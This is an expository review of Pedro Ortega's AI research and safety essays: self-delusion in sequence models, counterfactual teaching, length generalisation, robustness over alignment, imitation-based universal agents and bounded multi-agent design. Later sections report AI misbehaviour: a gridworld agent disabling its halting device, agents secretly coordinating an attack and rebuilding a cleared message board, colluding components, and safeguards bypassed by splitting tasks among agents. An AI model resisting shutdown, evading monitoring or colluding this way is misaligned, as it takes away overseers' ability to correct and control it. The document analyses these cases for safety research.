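Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the Bayes-optimal probability of another head is

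$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

so three heads in four tosses give 4/6, or about 0.67. Nobody gives the network this formula. But no other rule achieves a lower average prediction error over the whole family of coins, at least by the usual logarithmic measure, so training pushes the network towards it. Ortega and a large group of colleagues set out the general argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019).

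Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument on prediction tasks and slot-machine problems. They found that trained networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents. Since different computations can give the same answers, they also compared internal states, using the concept of simulation from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if there is a translation between their states that still holds after both receive the same input. In the coin example, the exact solution only has to store the numbers of heads and tails, so the network simulates it if its memory contains the equivalent of those two counts and updates them in the same way.

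Mikulik and colleagues found that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other. They also showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of meta-learning, meaning that further training does not move a network away from the optimal solution. They suggested that meta-learning could approximate optimal behaviour on problems that nobody can solve exactly. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because it requires an exact solution.

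Bayes-optimal agents also have a safety weakness. They optimize only for average reward, and they treat unknown odds as if they were known. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changes the training procedure to produce agents that are sensitive to risk and to missing knowledge, as people are in Ellsberg's two-box puzzle.

### Cheeseburgers or tacos

A sequence model that infers hidden facts from everything in its context also infers them from its own output when that output is part of the context. *Shaking the foundations*, whose authors include Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, addresses this by applying Ortega's Cambridge rule of treating actions as interventions to transformers and language models.

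It opens with an imaginary conversation in a fast-food restaurant. A customer asks an AI what is on the menu, and it answers cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it, saying the answer is tacos. The AI agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.6 for cheeseburgers and 0.4 for tacos, and that in its training data, people who talk about a menu are right nine times out of ten. The model says "cheeseburgers" and the customer says "tacos". If the model counts both statements as evidence, its probability for cheeseburgers is

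$$\frac{0.6\times0.9\times0.1}{0.6\times0.9\times0.1+0.4\times0.1\times0.9}=0.6$$

The customer's correction only cancels out the model's own guess. If the model then politely agrees, and that agreement carries no information, the probability of cheeseburgers stays at 0.6 and they remain the more likely answer next time. If the model instead counts only the customer's statement as evidence, the probability falls to $0.06/0.42$, or about 0.14.

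The mistake arises because the training data come from people who knew something the model does not. Ortega and colleagues reduce this to a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone watching the expert open box 1 can safely conclude that the prize is there. A model that imitates the expert without this knowledge opens a box at random, and the same reasoning then gives the wrong result:

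$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac12$$

Here $a$ is the choice of box, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks it as an intervention. The location of the prize is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the expert's action and the outcome.

When an imitator counts its own actions as evidence, they can outweigh the real evidence. In another example, an expert plays a slot machine with five arms, choosing the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.25. If an imitator pulls an arm and wins nothing, it should divide the odds that this arm is best, relative to any other arm, by three. But an imitator that also treats its own pull as the expert's multiplies those odds by six, so overall they double with each failure.

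In three sample runs of 20 pulls each, the imitator that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm twice, while the one that used interventions mostly chose the best arm by the end every time. These runs are illustrations at best, and weaker evidence than the arithmetic. In one of them, 19 of the 20 pulls went to the same arm, although an imitator of this expert should never choose any arm with probability above 0.6.

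Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that delusions do little harm when observations quickly reveal the hidden facts. For example, seeing the printed menu would outweigh the model's guess. They also note, as in the Cambridge work, that standard control methods avoid the problem.

### Training with an expert on call

A sequence model that treats every symbol alike has no built-in way to mark some as interventions, so Ortega and colleagues change the training. In each round, the expert sees the hidden fact and the model does not. The model predicts what the expert would do, draws its own action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert then reveals what it would have done in the same position, and the model's loss is $-\log P(\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the expert's action. But the history continues with the model's action, and the training algorithm does not backpropagate through that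 random draw.

They call this counterfactual teaching because the penalty is based on an action that nobody took. For observations they use ordinary, "factual" teaching, in which the model predicts what it will observe and is penalized according to what happened. In the game with the boxes, the model opens box 1 in many rounds and finds the prize there only half the time, so it learns that its own choice is not evidence of where the prize is.

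In DAgger, an earlier imitation method, an expert also labels situations that the learner's own actions have led to. These labels are meant to keep small errors from leading the learner into unfamiliar situations, so a sufficiently accurate learner hardly needs them. But when relevant facts are hidden from the learner, the expert remains necessary however large the model is and however much data it has.

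This is also the main limitation, since most training data are recordings and the expert is no longer available. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case with different hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem. Language adds another difficulty because any word may come from the user or the model, so a model has to learn two versions of each word. A history of three binary symbols then has 64 possible cases instead of eight. Ortega and colleagues did not test the remedy on a language model.

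### Delusions in language-model agents

Imitation learning researchers quickly took up the problem of recorded data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) credits the 2021 paper with the finding and traces the methods that followed. Some assume that the expert knows a hidden fact that stays the same throughout an episode, while others assume disturbances that are also hidden from the expert. The 2026 work allows hidden facts that change over time and that the expert only partly knows. All these methods rely on assumptions about what is hidden, as the 2021 paper had said they must. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) likewise concludes that, in newer models that predict actions and their consequences together, a larger model cannot make up for missing interventions or unrecorded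 confounders.

The closest evidence for language models comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. They also edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the scoring checked only each new addition, not the total carried over. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but still did worse when it had some.

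This resembles a delusion in which the hidden fact is how careful the writer is. Earlier mistakes suggest a careless writer, who is likely to make more. Sinha and colleagues describe a drift towards a personality that makes errors. But the list contained everything the models needed to know, so the experiment has no equivalent of the expert's private knowledge. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that only had to go up by one stayed correct where the running total had failed.

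Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is the most important change since 2021, because reasoning models now do much of the work of AI agents. But these models may have succeeded by ignoring their earlier answers, since their written reasoning did not refer to them and deleting the history also helped the other models. An agent cannot always ignore its past actions, because it has to remember which button it pressed to understand what happened next.

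Reasoning also creates new text that can mislead a model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning about a grid puzzle, added one sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct, and made it act at once. When the agent had put less than 70% probability on the move it would eventually have made, it always switched to the suggested one. When that probability was above 95%, it still switched 62.5% of the time. The agent treated the sentence as a reason to switch, although it contained no new information about the puzzle. Because the researchers wrote the sentence, the test shows how much weight an agent gives to text in its own voice, but not how often its own reasoning misleads it.

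A model could more easily discount its own words if it could recognise them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) show that some models can. Models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, were less uncertain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. Models without post-training showed no such difference. The effect was almost absent in models of about two billion parameters and clearest at about 70 billion.

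These findings revise the 2021 view that a network treats all symbols alike. But a model can recognise its own words and still treat them as evidence, and greater confidence after reading them could even be a sign of delusion. G. and Lindsey did not test agents whose context mixes their own text with documents and tool results. A direct test would be to hide a fact from a model, let it guess, and measure whether the guess alone changes its later estimates.

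Treating every action as an intervention also faces a theoretical objection. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that forms beliefs about whole universes that include itself, so it models its own actions as well as what it observes. This lets it reason about other agents that are trying to predict it. Ortega's rule suits an agent that is not part of the world it is learning about, and he still holds to the rule in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026).

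AI researchers have since also used "delusion" for problems that don't depend on a model mistaking its own actions for evidence. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for incorrect factual claims, and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes "delusional spiraling" in users whose chatbots keep agreeing with them.

### Inputs longer than those in training

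In his last major study from DeepMind, Ortega and his colleagues examined when a network that handles short inputs well also handles long ones. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023 with Delétang as first author, covers 20,910 trained models and 15 tasks. The hierarchy in the title ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. Checking whether a string contains an even number of ones takes only a fixed amount of memory. Reversing a string takes a stack, in which the last item stored is the first retrieved. Writing a string twice takes something closer to a tape that the machine can move along and reread.

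The ranking predicted fairly well which networks would handle strings longer than those in training. Plain recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, and transformers failed to generalise on tasks beyond the lowest level. LSTMs, recurrent networks with a better memory, also managed tasks that require counting. Only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on tasks at higher levels. In some cases, networks that fitted their training examples perfectly still failed on longer strings, even with more data and longer training.

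This matters for safety because a system can pass every test at the input lengths its developers try and still fail on slightly longer inputs. But the study applies to networks that answer directly, and current systems often write out intermediate steps. When Sinha and colleagues asked for a sum in a single turn, very large models without written reasoning could not reliably add more than six numbers, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176. Written steps give a transformer something like the tape it lacks, although the model still has to read and write each step correctly.

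## Kosen Labs, Daios and the case for robustness and imitation

Ortega left DeepMind in 2022 and, according to *CV and Bio*, became vice-president of research at Kosen Labs in London the same year. Welcome to the Jungle's *Kosen Labs*, a recruitment-site profile, describes a start-up of at most 20 people, with two founders from DeepMind and backing from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Framework Ventures. The company wanted to bring AI to decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain do the work of banks and exchanges. It planned to begin with automated market makers, programs that trade digital currencies from a shared pool of money. Protocol Labs' *Kosen Labs*, another jobs page, describes the company similarly. Neither profile mentions Ortega, and his own site gives only his title and the year, so it is unclear what he worked on there.

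Companies House, the official British register, lists Daios Technologies Limited (company number 14939929) as incorporated on 16 June 2023, with research and experimental development as its business. On his home page, Ortega calls Daios a start-up for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most kinds of mental work. Neither source shows who funds the company or how it earns money.

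Daios' best-documented work is MindScript, a programming language that Ortega released on 4 June 2024. Daios' *MindScript* (2024) explains that a programmer writes ordinary code for the steps they know how to program and describes the others in words. A language model then carries out the described steps, such as judging the mood of a sentence, for which there may be no exact procedure. The language strictly checks the form of the data, so a programmer can require a yes or a no. Comments in the code add looser constraints by telling the model what the data should mean. Daios calls the language "strictly experimental" and warns of bugs. The strict check catches answers in the wrong form, but an answer in the right form can still be wrong. Ortega's 2025 essay discusses the problem of catching AI's mistakes across a whole society.

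### Stem cells and angels

In *Beyond Alignment*, which was online by March 2025, Ortega argues that AI safety should not depend on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals and values that people intend. He compares general AI to pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into almost any cell in the body but can also become cancerous, so the body keeps only a small reserve of them and regulates them heavily. A spam filter is like a specialised cell because it does one job, whereas a general AI can write code, drive a car and make diagnoses. Ortega infers that such an adaptable system is hard to predict and needs more oversight.

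The inference is hasty, because a system can be adaptable in some respects and predictable in others. An AI without access to a bank account cannot move money, however inventive it is. The comparison also suggests specialization as a remedy, which the essay does not pursue. The body stays safe partly because nearly all its cells are specialized.

Ortega then turns from unpredictability to values, arguing that designers cannot list every bad behaviour in advance, that people disagree about what is good, and that a general AI can reinterpret its goals in new situations. Any goal the designers write down will therefore be incomplete, and the AI may satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose, as the agent in the boat race did. He adds that strict alignment could take away the flexibility that makes AI useful, and would let a small group of designers choose the values behind every decision.

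However, alignment research does not generally assume a fixed list of values. One common method trains models on people's comparisons between answers, as Ortega notes in his 2026 paper on imitation. Developers can repeat the training when they find new faults, and they often add monitoring and access limits in case it fails. Learned values may still be wrong in situations that nobody has tested, which supports a weaker version of Ortega's argument. This is a good reason to add further safeguards, but not to treat alignment as secondary.

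The essay then turns to people, who are also unpredictable. Societies dealt with this by setting up courts, elections, markets, and checks and balances, on the assumption that some people would misbehave, rather than by making everyone good. Ortega recalls James Madison's remark in *The Federalist Papers* that angels would need no government, and he compares alignment to trying to build an angel.

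But societies also shape people's values through upbringing, schooling and custom, and courts can cope only because most people choose to obey most laws. Ortega wants us to treat AI systems as dependents, like children, and parents do not rely on supervision alone. People also differ from AI systems in ways that help institutions work. They cannot copy themselves, they act at about the same speed as those who police them, and most of them fear punishment.

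Ortega also warns in the essay that AI can learn to predict and steer people's choices, which erodes the privacy and independent judgement that democracy depends on. If he is right, AI could weaken the institutions he expects to correct it.

### Two meanings of robustness

Ortega calls his alternative robustness. He wants society to be able to "catch, correct, and survive" the failures of AI systems. Developers would test their systems under stress, try them out in controlled settings with regulators before release, and monitor them in use. People might need a way to shut down advanced systems, like the circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock market crash. Regulators would judge AI by its results, much as they track a drug's side effects and withdraw it if necessary.

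Ortega would hold the individuals who design, deploy and maintain a system morally responsible for what it does, and he warns against letting them use a company's limited liability to avoid that responsibility. His reason is the humanist view that only people are full moral agents, however capable AI becomes. He contrasts this with a "fatalist" view, in which people would give up their special moral standing and might even let algorithms govern.

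In their 2018 division, Ortega and Maini used "robustness" to mean that an AI system keeps working when conditions change, whereas in the 2025 essay it means that society copes when the system fails. The 2018 division put monitoring and shutdown under assurance. It dealt with the design and operation of the system itself, and had no clear place for regulation of results or personal responsibility.

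These outside controls still depend partly on how the system behaves. In the gridworld tests, A2C learned to disable the device that sometimes halted it. A circuit breaker works only if the AI does not interfere with it, so designers have to either ensure beforehand that the AI will leave it alone or put the switch out of the AI's reach.

Personal responsibility also raises practical problems. One company may train a model, a second may build a product on it, and a customer may then give it a harmful task. The essay holds all the makers responsible but has no rule for dividing the blame among them. Fear of blame could lead people to hide failures, which would make monitoring harder.

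### Reacting in time

Ortega expects critics to call his approach reactive. He replies that "being reactive is only a sin if you react too slowly", and that controlled releases can expose real problems sooner than theorising about hypothetical ones. He also says his approach accounts for worst cases.

This reply sets a condition for success without showing that institutions can meet it. Suppose a fault does little harm at first, but the damage doubles every hour. After three hours the damage is eight times the original, and after a day it is nearly 17 million times. Ortega's examples leave more time to respond, because a dangerous drug or car usually harms people one case at a time. Even a fast response cannot undo permanent harm. Only prevention helps then, which includes alignment as well as the pre-release tests that Ortega recommends.

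Somebody must also notice a fault before it can be corrected. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. At one point OpenAI cleared the agents' message board without detecting it, and the agents eventually set it up again. OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems for these tests. The incident supports Ortega's call for constant oversight, but also shows that developers do not always provide it.

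### Learning to cook with a chef

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, a theoretical paper of March 2026, Ortega returns to the subject of his thesis, how an ideal agent should learn to act. The usual approach is to give the agent a reward to maximise, but Ortega points out that people acquire much of their competence from demonstrations, language and feedback. In a version for general readers, he uses the example of someone learning to cook with a chef. Sometimes the chef shows the next step, and sometimes the learner has to take it.

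The theory covers every computer program that could generate a complete record of both sides of such an exchange. Shorter programs start with larger weights, for example $w(p)=2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A 10-bit program then has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The agent then follows the Bayesian control rule, with programs in place of operation modes. It updates the weights only on what it observes, and acts by sampling a program and taking that program's next step.

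In Ortega's Cambridge work, the designer paired each hypothesis about the world with a suitable policy, so an agent that learned about the world also learned how to act. The 2026 theory has no such pairing. Two programs can make the same predictions about a kitchen and still produce different next steps for the cook. Since the agent does not count its own steps as evidence, it would have no way to choose between the two programs.

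Ortega solves this problem by having the chef and the learner take turns. When the chef demonstrates a step, the learner observes it and can count it as evidence. On its own turn, the learner uses the same prediction of what comes next, aiming to take the step the chef would have taken in its place.

### A budget of surprise

Let $\rho$ be the probability that the agent has to take a given step itself, and let $r$ be an upper limit on the odds $\rho/(1-\rho)$. Ortega proves that

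$$\sum_{t\ge1}\mathbb{E}\left[D(\mu_t\,\|\,M_t)\right]\;\le\;r\,C_\mu,\qquad C_\mu=-\ln w(p_\mu)$$

At the agent's turn $t$, $\mu_t$ is the distribution of what the world would have done, and $M_t$ is the distribution from which the agent draws its action. $D$ is relative entropy with natural logarithms, and $p_\mu$ is a program that describes the true world.

In the proof, the agent's total surprise at what the world produces can exceed the true program's by at most $C_\mu$, because the true program has weight $w(p_\mu)$ from the start. The bound also covers demonstrations, since they are part of what the world produces. A random draw decides whether the demonstrator or the agent takes each step, so the demonstrated steps are a fair sample of the steps the agent has to take itself. The factor $r$ corrects for how often each of them acts.

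If the world's program is 1,000 bits long, for instance, $C_\mu$ is about 693. When the world always has exactly one next step and the agent takes half the steps, the agent makes at most 693 mistakes on average, however long it runs. If it takes nine in ten, the limit rises to about 6,240, because it sees fewer demonstrations for each step of its own.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of text. For a one-megabyte program, the limit with equal turns is about 5.5 million mistakes. The theorem also doesn't limit when mistakes happen, so a serious one could still come after years of perfect behaviour.

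The conditions are also strict. The world must follow a fixed computable rule. The probability $\rho$ may depend on the history the agent has seen, but the draw must not depend on what the world would do next. The odds must also stay below $r$ forever, so the learner always needs more demonstrations, much as the 2021 remedy for delusions needed an expert to be available.

Ortega describes two ways in which learning from demonstrations can fail. If the chef demonstrates easy dishes and leaves the hard ones to the learner, the demonstrations are a biased sample. If the learner can tell from a cue whether it is about to watch or act, it may learn a rule for watching that does not work when it acts.

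He also concedes that no computer can run the ideal agent. For any computable agent, there is a computable world in which it fails. An agent that succeeds in every world up to a given program length must have a program whose own length grows in proportion to that limit. The theory therefore describes an ideal limit, although Ortega thinks it fits language models unusually well because they too use one mechanism to predict text and to produce it.

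### AIXI and the careless chef

AIXI, the ideal agent that had prompted Ortega's thesis, starts from the same preference for simplicity. As Hutter describes it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI combines a prior that favours simple environments with decision theory, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Ortega drops the reward maximisation. His agent takes its purpose from the behaviour it observes, whereas AIXI's designers have to supply a reward and decide how far into the future it counts.

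That behaviour can include maximising a reward, following a set of rules or staying within a safety limit. Ortega proves that an agent can be taught any finite collection of computable rules like these, and when each one applies. New tasks keep appearing in this set-up, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising answers.

Reward and imitation lead to different results when the teacher is flawed. Suppose the chef puts too much salt in one dish in ten, at random. An agent rewarded for good taste could learn to cook better than the chef. The ideal imitator would approach the chef's rate of one bad dish in ten and continue at that rate indefinitely, and by the theorem's measure it would be an error for it to stop spoiling dishes.

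Imitation does better when the flaw is in the reward. In the boat race, an agent that imitated people doing laps would also do laps, whatever the reward.

The theorem guarantees that the agent comes to resemble its teachers, whether they are good or bad. If it learns from people who lie, it will lie about as often as they do in the same situations. Ortega says his results are not safety guarantees, because they limit how far the agent departs from its target, not the consequences of its actions. Designers no longer have to write down a reward, but they still have to choose whose behaviour the agent learns from, which is also a specification problem. An imitating agent would therefore still need the outside checks that Ortega called for in 2025.

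### Limited parts and the whole

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, June 2026) applies such checks inside AI systems. The position paper, whose ten authors include Ortega and Oxford researchers, argues that developers should treat limits on information, computing power, authority and tools as design choices. Ortega's Tübingen work treated such limits as facts that a theory of choice had to describe, whereas here developers would impose them on purpose, dividing a task among specialised components and controlling what passes between them. A component that reads private data, for example, need not be able to contact the outside world. Harmful behaviour would then have to cross a boundary where people or other programs could notice and stop it. Investigators could also trace responsibility to particular roles, which would help with the question of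 how to divide blame that the 2025 essay left open.

Hyland and colleagues admit that safe parts need not make a safe whole. If $P_1,\ldots,P_n$ are the guarantees for the individual components and $G$ is the desired property of the entire system, then in general

$$P_1\wedge\cdots\wedge P_n\;\nRightarrow\;G$$

Components may collude, or together regain an ability the designers withheld from each one. A component that checks another's work may also share its blind spots. Hyland and colleagues call for theorems that establish when local guarantees hold for the whole system, and accept that without them, dividing a system into modules is only an engineering heuristic. Anderson draws the same lesson from recent incidents, including one in which hackers got past safeguards on individual agents by splitting a harmful task among them.
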